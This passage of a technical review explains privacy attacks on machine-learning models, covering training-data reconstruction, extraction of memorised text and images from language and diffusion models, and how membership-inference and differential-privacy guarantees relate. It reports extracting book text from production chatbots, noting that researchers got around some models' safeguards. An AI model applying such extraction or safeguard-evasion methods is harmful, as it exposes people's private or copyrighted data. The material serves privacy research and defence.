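3. The attacker submits a guess at Ana's record.
4. The attacker wins if the guess is within an error tolerance $\eta$ of the real record.

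What the attacker believes before seeing the model is the prior $\pi$, which gives a probability to every record that Ana's might be. The robustness condition that Salem and colleagues later adopted requires that no attack $R$ win with a probability above $\gamma$:

$$\Pr_{Z \sim \pi}\big[\ell(Z, R(\theta)) \le \eta\big] \le \gamma$$

Here $Z$ is the missing record, $\theta$ is the model trained with it, and $\ell$ measures the error of the guess. Few real attackers know every other record, but a defence that stops this attacker also stops weaker ones.

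The baseline is the success rate of the best single guess $z_0$ that the attacker could make from the prior alone:

$$\kappa(\eta) = \max_{z_0}\ \Pr_{Z \sim \pi}\big[\ell(Z, z_0) \le \eta\big]$$

Suppose only Ana's age is missing, and the attacker considers every age from 20 to 79 equally likely. A guess of 50 is within two years of 5 of the 60 possible ages, so the baseline is 8.3%. With a tolerance of five years, it is 18.3%. If the attacker knows that Ana is between 75 and 79, a guess of 77 is always within two years, so the baseline is 100% and access to the model can't improve on it.

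A weaker baseline would mistake the attacker's prior knowledge for a leak. In the earlier example, where 95% of people have no criminal record, guessing at random in those proportions would be right 90.5% of the time. Always answering "no record" would be right 95% of the time, so it would look like a small leak.

Nobody can write down the exact prior for images, so Balle and colleagues compare each reconstruction with whichever of the images the attacker already had is closest to the missing one. This standard is demanding because an attacker who doesn't have the missing image can't tell which of the others is closest to it.

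In this game the attacker has to recover one chosen record. Recovering any record at all can be far easier. If a model trained on ten million records leaks one in every 100,000, an attacker could recover about 100 of them, while the chance that Ana's is among them is one in 100,000. But an attacker who will accept any record must also tell real records from false ones.

### Training a network to read the weights

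For some simple models, an informed adversary can calculate the missing record exactly. When linear regression fits a line to data, the errors of its predictions add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by the inputs. Suppose a hospital fits the line $y = 1 + x$ to three patients. Ben has $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and Carla has $x = 3$, $y = 3$, so the line is too high by 1 for each of them. Ana's error must then be $-2$, and the second condition gives

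$$1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3 - 2x = 0$$

so her $x$ is 2. The line predicts 3 there, which is too low by 2, so her $y$ is 5. Balle and colleagues prove that a similar calculation works for a broad family of models, including logistic regression, whether or not the model overfits.

Neural networks rarely allow such a calculation, so the attacker trains another network, the reconstructor, to reverse the training:

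1. The attacker collects thousands of images that resemble the missing one.
2. For each image, the attacker trains a shadow model on the known records plus that image.
3. The reconstructor learns to take a shadow model's weights as input and return the image that went into its training.
4. The attacker feeds the hospital's weights into the reconstructor, which returns an estimate of Ana's scan.

Balle and colleagues tested this on small classifiers of digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10), with 1,000 missing images for each. The table shows the average squared error per pixel. An attack succeeds if its error is below the figure in the first row.

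| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack using only the model's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Standard attack, model uses ReLU | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker doesn't know the initial weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The standard attack worked even though the models barely overfitted. Training on the missing image with 50,000 others instead of 5,000 did not protect it. Using ReLU activations made the attack harder, probably because more than 60% of the weights then received no update from that image.

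The attack depends on knowing the random weights from which training began. Without them it failed, even when Balle and colleagues trained five million shadow models on digits. A developer who trains from scratch can keep these weights secret, but one who fine-tunes a public model starts from weights that anyone can download. Random batches also weakened the attack when the learning rate was high. The attack also takes a lot of computation. The attacker needed about 8,000 shadow models for digits and 10,000 for photographs before its reconstructions were closer to the target than the most similar image it already had. Training that many copies of a large model would be impractical.

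### Solving the equations that training leaves behind

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, attack a classifier without any of its training records. They rely on a theorem about certain ReLU networks that learn to separate two classes. If training continues long enough in very small steps, the weights approach, up to a scaling factor, a weighted sum of gradients:

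$$\theta = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $x_i$ is a training record and $y_i$ is its class, $1$ or $-1$. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is zero for every record except those on the margin, the ones the network separates least clearly. The other records don't contribute to this equation, so the attack can't recover them.

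The attacker knows the weights $\theta$ and searches for the images and multipliers. The attacker starts with random ones, calculates the sum on the right, and adjusts them until the sum is as close as possible to $\theta$. The search resembles gradient matching, but the images and multipliers have to reproduce the result of the whole training run. The weights may contain enough information to recover the images. In the test on photographs, the network had about 4.1 million weights, each giving one equation, while the 500 training images contained about 1.5 million unknown pixel values.

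Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of slightly noisy but recognisable training images from two networks, one that classified images as animals or vehicles and one that classified digits as odd or even. However, they picked the best results by comparing about 100,000 candidates with the real training images, which an attacker couldn't do. They also trained the networks for a million passes over the data, and larger training sets made reconstruction harder. They couldn't fully explain why their search found real images when other solutions might exist.

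*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are infinitely many other solutions. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient for a record is the record itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of records. Two records of the same class, $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$, each with a multiplier of 1, add up to $(4, 4)$. A single record $(2, 2)$ with a multiplier of 2 gives the same total, as do $(-98, 102)$ and $(102, -98)$ with multipliers of 1. All of these records are also equally far from the boundary between the classes, so the attacker can't use the margin to tell them apart.

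In the networks studied, one can merge two records in this way if they have the same class and activate the same neurons. One can also split a record in two if both new records keep its class and activate the same neurons. If the training data leave some direction unused, for example because some pixels are black in every image, these false records can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

Refael and colleagues tested whether the search would find such solutions, since their existence doesn't prove that it would. They trained a network on 500 artificial records at a fixed distance from zero, then started the search at various distances. Every run satisfied the equations about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance got further from the true one. They also added a secret constant to every pixel of some CIFAR-10 photographs before training. With 0.5 added,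 the attack recovered only vague features of a few images, and with 5 added, it recovered nothing useful.

These results don't refute the earlier reconstructions, because an attacker who knows that the data are photographs normally knows the range of the pixel values, and Haim and colleagues used this knowledge. Some ambiguity remains, because the average of two valid photographs is also within the range, and many of Refael and colleagues' reconstructions looked like such averages. An attacker without the originals might mistake a blend of two patients' scans for a real scan. The secret constant is at best a partial defence, since an attacker may be able to infer it from the model.

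The two papers also seem to disagree about longer training. Haim and colleagues found that it improved their reconstructions, while Refael and colleagues conclude that it makes a network less vulnerable. Both may be right, because the effect depends on where the attacker starts. Longer training makes the equations more accurate, which helps an attacker who starts close to the real data. But it also allows false solutions to lie further from the real data, which misleads an attacker who doesn't start close to it.

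### A benchmark for reconstructed images

*SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten attacks under stricter rules. The attacker must return exactly as many images as the training set contains, and can't use the originals to choose the best reconstructions. Seven of the attacks search for an image that satisfies some condition, such as the model confidently identifying it as a certain person. Two train a network to turn the model's outputs back into images, and the tenth is Haim and colleagues' attack.

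Wen and colleagues use three kinds of measure. The first compares the two sets as wholes. A ready-made image network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the mean $\nu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \nu_{\text{real}} - \nu_{\text{rec}} \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{real}} + \Sigma_{\text{rec}} - 2\big(\Sigma_{\text{real}}^{1/2}\, \Sigma_{\text{rec}}\, \Sigma_{\text{real}}^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)$$

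A lower score means the sets are more alike. The second measure matches each reconstruction with the most similar training image and averages the similarity. It also reports coverage, the share of training images matched at least once. If an attacker returns four versions of Ana's face for a training set of four people, the similarity may be high but the coverage is 25%. Finally, a language model visually assesses high-quality reconstructions in place of a person.

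None of the attacks reconstructed a training set exactly. The table shows three of them applied to a model that recognises celebrities. Revealer searches among the faces that an image generator can produce. DeepDream searches for images that the model classifies confidently, with a penalty for unnatural ones. Inv-Alignment uses only the model's outputs.

| Attack | FID, 1,000 photographs | FID, 20,000 | PSNR, 1,000 | PSNR, 20,000 | Coverage, 20,000 |
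|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealer | 117 | 93 | 9.1 dB | 10.7 dB | 32% |
| DeepDream | 337 | 370 | 9.2 dB | 14.0 dB | 8% |
| Inv-Alignment | 344 | 358 | 11.3 dB | 14.3 dB | 8% |

Even the best of these PSNRs is about what a plain grey rectangle can score. The PSNR also rose as the training set grew, although the models memorised less. Wen and colleagues measure memorisation by how much more often models label a photograph correctly when it was in their training set than when it wasn't. This difference fell from 1.00 with 1,000 photographs to 0.30 with 20,000. The PSNR probably rose because almost any face has a closer lookalike among 20,000 people than among 1,000. A reconstruction can therefore get closer to its nearest training image without containing more information about any particular person.

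FID has a similar weakness. Revealer's generator learned from similar faces, so its output can resemble the training set as a group without reproducing any one photograph. FID can also differ from human judgement. Inv-Alignment produced clearly visible faces but had a much worse FID than an attack that scored 235 with images that were sometimes hard to recognise as faces.

### Extraction from generative models

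A generative model produces text or images of the same kind as its training data, so an attacker can recover training data by finding outputs that are copies of it, without reversing the training. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated hundreds of thousands of texts with GPT-2 and used membership inference to select 1,800 likely copies. Of these, 604 contained text memorised from the training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 10,000 training texts from ChatGPT for about $200.

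The same idea works for images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of 350,000 images that appeared many times in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They generated 500 images from each caption and looked for captions that repeatedly gave almost the same picture. They recovered about 100 training images this way, a tiny share even of the most duplicated images. The low overall rate does not protect a person whose photograph is among those recovered.

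All three attacks aimed to recover any training example, whereas researchers measuring how much a language model has memorised usually test chosen texts. They split a 100-token passage from the training data in half, give the model the first 50 tokens, and count the passage as extracted if the model continues with exactly the next 50. This test resembles attribute inference because the attacker already knows half the passage.

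The usual version of the test always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each passage gets a yes or a no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how this misses leaks. In one example, a model with 12 billion weights got the first 36 tokens of a continuation right. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and never returned to the correct text. But chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and when sampled this way the model produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

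Hayes and colleagues therefore count tries. If a model produces the continuation with probability $q$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1 - (1-q)^n$. A passage is $(n, p)$-extractable if this chance is at least $p$, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

For a passage with a 1% chance per try, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of success needs $\log 0.1 / \log 0.99 = 229.1$, which rounds up to 230 tries. For the passage with a 16.2% chance, 14 are enough. Researchers can calculate the chance per try in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens, so they don't have to generate all these texts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the measure to language models that don't write from left to right.

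How many wrong outputs an attacker can tolerate depends on what they want and whether they can check it. An attacker who can test whether credit card numbers work may be satisfied with one correct number in 1,000 outputs, but an attacker looking for a particular patient's diagnosis may have no way to tell which of the 1,000 is correct.

### Whole books

Books are useful for testing extraction because anyone can compare the output with the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. They moved a 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time, and counted a passage as extracted if the chance of an exact 50-token continuation was at least 0.1%. Even 0.1% is a strict threshold, because the model has to give each of the 50 tokens a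 probability of about 87% on average.

Most models had memorised little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some famous ones, including nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel's opening chapter, it generated an almost perfect copy of the whole book.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, and their users can't see token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the largest share of the first Harry Potter novel that they extracted from each in August and September 2025:

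| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Newer models have since replaced all four models, so the figures may not apply to current products. The figures also can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from the best single run and the settings differed between models. A plain request was enough for Gemini and Grok, but Ahmed and colleagues had to get around the safeguards of the other two. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score may be due more to that refusal than to a lack of memorisation. For most combinations of book and model, the share recovered was 10% or less.

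A bestseller is also a poor guide to the risk for Ana's medical notes. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the web, and repetition makes memorisation more likely, just as it makes membership inference more likely to succeed. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. This range is so wide that the risk for a text that appears only once remains very uncertain.

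### Memorised or guessed?

A model can also produce a training text because the text is easy to predict. A sentence such as "the patient was discharged in stable condition" may appear in Ana's notes, but a model could write it without having seen them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages that were in the training data and 5,000 from articles written after the data were collected.

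| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | False positive rate from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10 tokens, guessing could explain about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50 tokens, the only match among the unseen passages came from text that was in the training data after all. The unseen articles are newer, a weakness that also affected tests of membership inference. If recent events are harder to predict, the false positive rate for older articles is higher than these figures suggest.

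The choice of match length has already caused a dispute. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned chatbots could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words. The researchers gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt and had it generate 100 versions, so they searched for matches in about 100 times as much text as the book contains. They removed five-word phrases that the summary shared with the book, but a summary can also make the rest of the wording easier to guess. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine. Without a test on books that the models had never seen, nobody can tell how much of the reported figure is guesswork.

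One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a given text, and treats success as evidence that the model memorised the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used it to get a well-known line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky from Llama 2. But they also got a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training. Success with this method therefore isn't evidence that the model memorised Gretzky's line, although it may well have.

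For whole books, they compared an older book with a newer one by the same author, published after the model's training data was collected. They first removed the newer book's quotations from older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a Hunger Games novel. Llama 3.1 70B gave every remaining passage a probability of at most $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$, depending on the book. A passage from the older book counts as memorised if its probability is above this limit.

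By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet an attacker with 100,000 tries per passage could extract only 12.3% of the book word for word with near certainty. Extracting a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 tries a second. Memorised text that nobody can extract may still matter for privacy, because an attacker who has a copy of the text can calculate its probability and use that for membership inference.

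### Training without the record

Unseen texts show how well a model can guess texts of a certain kind, but Ana's notes may be easier to guess than others. A more direct control, as in LiRA, is to train further models without her record and see how often they produce the same output. Wen and colleagues' memorisation score, which comes from earlier work by Feldman, makes this comparison for a classifier's labels. For a generated text $x$, the equivalent would be

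$$\Pr[\text{output } x \mid \text{trained with } x] - \Pr[\text{output } x \mid \text{trained without } x]$$

Some invented figures show what the difference measures:

| Output | With the record | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard phrase from Ana's notes | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| A famous poem, with one of its many web pages removed | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Ana's seven-digit telephone number | 5% | 0.00001% | about 5 points |

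Only the telephone number leaked because of Ana's record. The same test works for a typical face. If a generator trained without Ana's photograph produces an equally good likeness of her, the photograph didn't cause the resemblance. The comparison also fits the reconstruction game, where an informed adversary has all the other records and could train the model without Ana's. Anything the adversary could guess from that model belongs in the baseline.

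Even when the difference is zero, the model may have memorised the text from other copies, as it did the poem. If Ana's telephone number appears on ten pages, removing one page may change almost nothing, and anyone could still get the number by asking the model. To measure her risk, the researchers would have to leave out everything that contains the number.

Retraining is affordable for small classifiers but rarely for large language models, although Banaei and colleagues approximated it by repeating only the middle stage of one model's training. Outsiders studying a commercial chatbot have to rely on long exact matches and on comparisons with texts the model can't have seen.

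## Whether protection against one leak protects against the others

Developers often test a model only for membership inference, and take a good result as evidence that the model won't leak the records themselves. This is safe only if the attacker in the test knows as much as the attackers the developer is worried about, and if the result is good for each person in the data as well as on average. Differential privacy gives firmer protection against both membership inference and input reconstruction, but not against property inference.

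### The argument from membership to reconstruction

The usual reasoning goes like this:

1. If an attacker can reconstruct Ana's record from the hospital's model, the attacker can tell that the hospital used it.
2. No attacker can tell whether the hospital used Ana's record.
3. So no attacker can reconstruct it.

A model that withstands membership inference should also withstand reconstruction, because membership inference seems to be the easier attack. Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem, and deciding whether one record was in the training set should be easier than finding it among all possible records. They also point out that a perfect reconstruction of the whole training set would reveal who was in it.

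The first premise fails when the attacker gets the record right by guessing. In *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) measured how often this happens. Their attacker has a published table of synthetic or altered records, knows some facts about a real person, and fills in the rest. They call this reconstruction, but it is attribute inference. They ran the same attacks on people whose records were used to make the table and on other people from the same population. The figures below are for guessing whether someone in US census data had a high income. The score gives more weight to rare answers, and always guessing the most common answer scores 50.

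| How the table was made | People in the data | Other people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records with some cells removed | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM, a diffusion model | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop, a statistical method | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST, with differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

With Synthpop, a correct guess about Ana's income is very weak evidence that she was in the data, because the attacks did almost as well on people who weren't in the data. A correct guess is much stronger evidence with TabDDPM.

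Golob and colleagues also turned their reconstruction attack into a membership test, which treats people as likely members if the attack fills in their hidden fields well. They compared it with a standard test that looks for near-copies of a person's record in the published table. The two tests ranked the methods almost identically by how much they leak, but they often picked out different people, so an auditor who ran only one would miss many of those at risk. With TabDDPM, 3,269 of the 10,000 members scored above the median on one test and below it on the other, compared with the roughly 5,000 expected if the tests were unrelated. Members flagged only by the near-copy test were mostly typical people, while those flagged only by the reconstruction test were more often unusual.

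### Reductions and separations

To find out which protections imply others, Salem and colleagues compare the privacy games for each leak. They measure an attacker's advantage over a baseline, so lucky guesses don't count. A game $G_1$ is reducible to a game $G_2$, written $G_1 \preceq_c G_2$, if anyone with an attack $A$ on $G_2$ could use it to build an attack $B$ on $G_1$ such that

$$\text{advantage}_{G_1}(B) \ge c \cdot \text{advantage}_{G_2}(A)$$

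for some fixed $c$ above zero. Attacks carry over from $G_2$ to $G_1$, so protection carries over in the opposite direction, from $G_1$ to $G_2$. If no attacker has an advantage above $p$ in $G_1$, then none has an advantage above $p/c$ in $G_2$. With $p = 0.01$ and $c = 1/2$, the limit for $G_2$ is 0.02. With $c$ equal to one in a million, the limit is 10,000, which is useless because an advantage can't exceed 1.

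To prove a separation, written $G_1 \not\preceq G_2$, it is enough to find one training procedure that resists attacks in $G_1$ but leaks in $G_2$. That procedure can be very artificial, so a separation shows that protection isn't guaranteed to carry over from $G_1$ to $G_2$, but not how often it does for ordinary models.

The strongest attacker in the comparison is the differential privacy distinguisher. This attacker chooses two data sets that differ in one record, receives a model trained on one of them, and guesses which one it was. The main results are:

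| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| $\text{Distinguisher} \preceq_1 \text{Membership}$ | Resistance to the distinguisher gives equal resistance to membership inference |
| $\text{Distinguisher} \preceq \text{Reconstruction}$ | It also gives resistance to reconstruction, under certain conditions |
| $\text{Membership} \preceq_1 \text{Attribute}$ | Resistance to membership inference gives equal resistance to attribute inference |
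| $\text{Attribute} \preceq_{1/m} \text{Membership}$ | The reverse holds too, but the limit is $m$ times looser if the unknown field has $m$ possible values |
| $\text{Reconstruction} \preceq_{1/N} \text{Membership}$ | Resistance to reconstruction gives a limit on membership inference that is $N$ times looser, where $N$ is the number of possible records |
| $\text{Membership} \not\preceq \text{Reconstruction}$ | Resistance to membership inference doesn't guarantee resistance to reconstruction |
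| $\text{Membership} \not\preceq \text{Distinguisher}$ and $\text{Reconstruction} \not\preceq \text{Distinguisher}$ | Resistance to either of these attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to the distinguisher |
| $\text{Distinguisher} \not\preceq \text{Property}$ and $\text{Property} \not\preceq \text{Membership}$ | Property inference is separate from the other leaks in both directions |

The result for attribute inference seems to conflict with *RAPID* (2026) because the two measure an attacker's success differently. *RAPID* argues that differential privacy prevents membership inference effectively but does not directly limit how accurately an attacker can infer a person's attributes. It counts every correct inference, including those that come from patterns in the population. Salem and colleagues measure only how much better the attacker does on people in the training set than on others, which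 is close to the last column of the income table.

### What resistance to the distinguisher guarantees

Anyone with a membership attack can use it to play the distinguisher's game. The distinguisher draws all but one record of a training set at random, then draws two candidates for the remaining place. The hospital trains on one of the two, and the distinguisher runs the membership attack on the first candidate. This is the ordinary membership game, so the attack's advantage is the same. The distinguisher could also have chosen records that are much harder to protect, such as extreme outliers, so a model that resists the distinguisher protects unusual patients too.

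Differential privacy directly limits the distinguisher's advantage. In *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) prove a formula that gives a limit of about 0.05 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is tiny. In *Bounding Membership Inference*, Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) show that drawing the training set at random from a larger pool also lowers the highest precision a membership attack can reach.

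For reconstruction, the distinguisher again draws two candidates, this time from the attacker's prior. If they are too similar to tell apart, the distinguisher tosses a coin. Otherwise the distinguisher runs the reconstruction attack and names the candidate closer to its output. If the attack gets within an error of $\eta$ with probability $\gamma$, the distinguisher's advantage is at least

$$2\alpha\left(\gamma - \tfrac12\right)$$

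where $\alpha$ is the chance, in the least favourable case, that a second candidate differs from the first by more than $2\eta$. The measure of error must behave like a distance, and $\gamma$ must be at least one half.

In the earlier example, the attacker knew everything about Ana except her age and considered every age from 20 to 79 equally likely. With a tolerance of two years, $\alpha$ is 0.85. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time would give the distinguisher an advantage of at least 0.68. If differential privacy limits that advantage to 0.05, no such attack can exist. But the theorem rules out only attacks that succeed more than about 53% of the time. It doesn't exclude an attack that succeeds 40% of the time, which would be a serious leak because blind guessing succeeds only 8.3% of the time.

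The theorem is weak because it uses only the distinguisher's advantage, a difference between two probabilities. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred is a 10,000-fold increase, but the difference is less than 0.01. The $\varepsilon$ in differential privacy also limits the ratio, and Balle and colleagues used this to derive limits on reconstruction that apply even to attacks that succeed less than half the time.

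Resistance to reconstruction doesn't guarantee resistance to the distinguisher, because reconstruction success is averaged over the attacker's prior. Suppose a model reveals a patient's record perfectly if the patient has one of two extremely rare diseases, and otherwise reveals nothing. A reconstruction attacker who considers such patients very unlikely will rarely succeed. But the distinguisher can choose two such patients as the candidates and win every time.

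### A model that publishes only the share of women

The difference between membership inference and reconstruction is easiest to see in a model that is a single number. Suppose each of the hospital's 10,000 records contains only the patient's sex, and the hospital publishes the share of women, 52%. Anyone can then work out that 5,200 of the patients are women.

The ordinary membership attacker learns almost nothing about Ana. Including her changes the count by at most one, while the random selection of the other patients changes it by about 50. Salem and colleagues prove that if half the population are women, the attacker's advantage is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 patients.

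An informed adversary knows the sex of the other 9,999 patients. If 5,199 of them are women, Ana must be a woman, and the attacker has reconstructed her whole record with certainty. The distinguisher succeeds in the same way. The model also reveals the population's make-up, since an attacker deciding between 30% and 50% women would almost never be wrong. Salem and colleagues use a sum like this to show that protection against membership inference does not guarantee protection against reconstruction, the distinguisher or property inference.

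Real records have more than one field, so one such number would reveal only Ana's sex. But a hospital may publish many totals. Golob and colleagues describe Dinur and Nissim's theorem that answering too many counting questions too accurately lets an attacker reconstruct nearly the whole data set. This result motivated differential privacy.

The second premise of the argument was therefore too vague. "No attacker can tell" was true of an attacker who didn't know the other patients' records, but the reconstruction attacker knew them. To restore the link between reconstruction and membership inference, Salem and colleagues give both attackers the same knowledge. In their strong membership game, the attacker knows all the training records but one and must say which of two candidates is the missing record. If a reconstruction attack gets within $\eta$ of the true record with probability $\gamma$,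 and the two candidates are more than $2\eta$ apart, the membership attacker's advantage is at least $2\gamma - 1$. For example, a 95% success rate in reconstruction implies an advantage of at least 0.9.

In the one-number model, this attacker would have an advantage of 1 when one candidate is a woman and the other a man. A membership test can therefore provide evidence that reconstruction would fail, but only for attackers who know no more than the one in the test. A hospital's staff, or several participants in federated learning who pool their data, may know a large share of the other records.

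### A model that publishes one random record

Protection can be good on average and still leave someone completely exposed, even when the attackers have the same knowledge. Suppose the hospital's "model" is one patient's full record, chosen at random from 10,000, and no two people have identical records.

The best membership attacker answers "member" if the candidate is the published record and "non-member" otherwise. This identifies one member in 10,000 and never mislabels a non-member, so the advantage is 1 in 10,000. Giving the attacker all the other records barely helps. An informed adversary who wants Ana's record also has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it from the model. Each time the hospital runs the procedure, it completely exposes one patient, even though the reductions all hold and the procedure looks very safe by all of these measures.

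Testing each record separately over many training runs revealed the leak in Aerni and colleagues' absurd "defence", but it wouldn't reveal this one. Their example exposed the same person every time, whereas here the exposed patient varies from run to run, and no patient's risk exceeds 1 in 10,000. The attack's precision does reveal the problem, since every record it flags as a training member is one. Untargeted extraction also reveals it, since an attacker who will accept anyone's record succeeds every time.

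The procedure satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$. This is why developers usually set $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records, as Humphries and colleagues note. It should be far below that, because with $\delta = 1/100{,}000$ the definition would still allow the hospital to publish a random patient's full record in one training run out of ten. DP-SGD doesn't work like this, since it adds noise to every step.

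### Why differential privacy leaves property inference open

Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, while property inference uses the combined effect of thousands. To prove that the first doesn't prevent the second, Salem and colleagues add noise to the count of women:

$$\text{published count} = \text{number of women} + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

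This is a standard way to satisfy differential privacy for $\varepsilon$ below 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1/100{,}000$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 48 patients. That is enough to hide whether Ana is a woman, even from someone who knows the sex of every other patient. But with 10,000 patients, it changes the share of women by only about half a percentage point, so the attacker can easily tell 30% from 50%. With a million patients, the same noise changes the share by less than 0.01 points. Property inference gets easier as the data set grows because the noise needed to protect one person stays the same.

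The guarantee extends to groups, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. For $k$ records, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Changing the share of women from 50% to 30% means changing 2,000 records, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{200}$, which is no protection. For a property that depends on ten records, the factor is about 2.7. Strict differential privacy can therefore hide whether the data include anyone with a very rare disease, but it can't hide the share of women.

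Salem and colleagues credit the first observation of the problem to Ateniese and colleagues, who had built a differentially private classifier of network traffic that still revealed whether its training data included traffic from Google. Ateniese and colleagues argued informally from visible differences between two models. The experiment described earlier is stronger practical evidence, because DP-SGD gave no protection to models of census data if the attacker trained the reference models in the same way.

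Protection against property inference doesn't protect individuals either. Suppose two hospitals draw on identical populations, and the only secret is which hospital supplied the data. A "model" that publishes every patient's record without the hospital's name gives no clue to the secret, so it resists property inference perfectly. But anyone can check whether Ana is on the list and read her record. Similarly, resampling a hospital's data to hide the share of women doesn't guarantee that its model won't leak information about individual patients.

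Developers who want both kinds of protection need a separate defence for each. Attribute privacy offers a formal guarantee for chosen properties, but according to *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, that guarantee doesn't directly give a useful limit on the attacker's accuracy in the property game.

### Turning a membership test into a reconstruction attack

An attacker with a good membership test could, in principle, reconstruct records by trying possible ones until the test accepts one. The reduction by Salem and colleagues uses a very crude version of this, in which the attacker picks one possible record at random, submits it as the reconstruction if the membership attack accepts it, and otherwise gives up. With $N$ possible records, the advantage falls by a factor of $N$.

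If only Ana's age is missing and there are 60 possible ages, a membership advantage of 0.6 becomes a reconstruction advantage of 0.01. For a small greyscale scan of 256 by 256 pixels, $N$, the number of possible images, has more than 157,000 digits, so the reconstruction advantage is effectively zero. Trying many candidates would improve the odds, but even a low false-positive rate can produce many false matches when the list is long.

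Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, work out how accurate the test must be:

1. The attacker designs a family of data distributions. Chance picks one, and the attacker learns which.
2. The attacker draws a list of $N = n^2/\delta$ candidate records from it. Here $\delta$ is a chosen probability of failure, not the one in differential privacy.
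3. The hospital's $n$ training records are drawn at random from this list, and the hospital trains its model on them.
4. The attacker runs the membership test on every candidate and keeps those it accepts.

With 1,000 training records and $\delta = 0.01$, the list needs 100 million candidates to make it unlikely that the hospital draws the same record twice. The test's false positive rate must be of order $\delta^2/n^2$, or 1 in 10 billion, which gives an expected 0.01 or so false positives on the whole list. If the test also recognises half of the members, the attacker gets about 500 genuine records and probably no false ones.

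At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the usual benchmark for a strict membership test, the same list would produce about 100,000 false records alongside the 500 genuine ones. Even at 0.001%, the strictest threshold in the LiRA tests described earlier, it would produce about 1,000. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10 billion would also take tens of billions of non-members, so no ordinary experiment could confirm that a test is good enough.

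The attacker in this game already has a list that includes every training record. Wen and colleagues make the same assumption when they suggest that reconstruction could be based on membership inference. The assumption is realistic for some data, such as short codes or entries in a known register. With scans, though, an attacker who had such a list would already have Ana's scan and would only need to find out which one it was.

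### Accurate learners that must leak on some data

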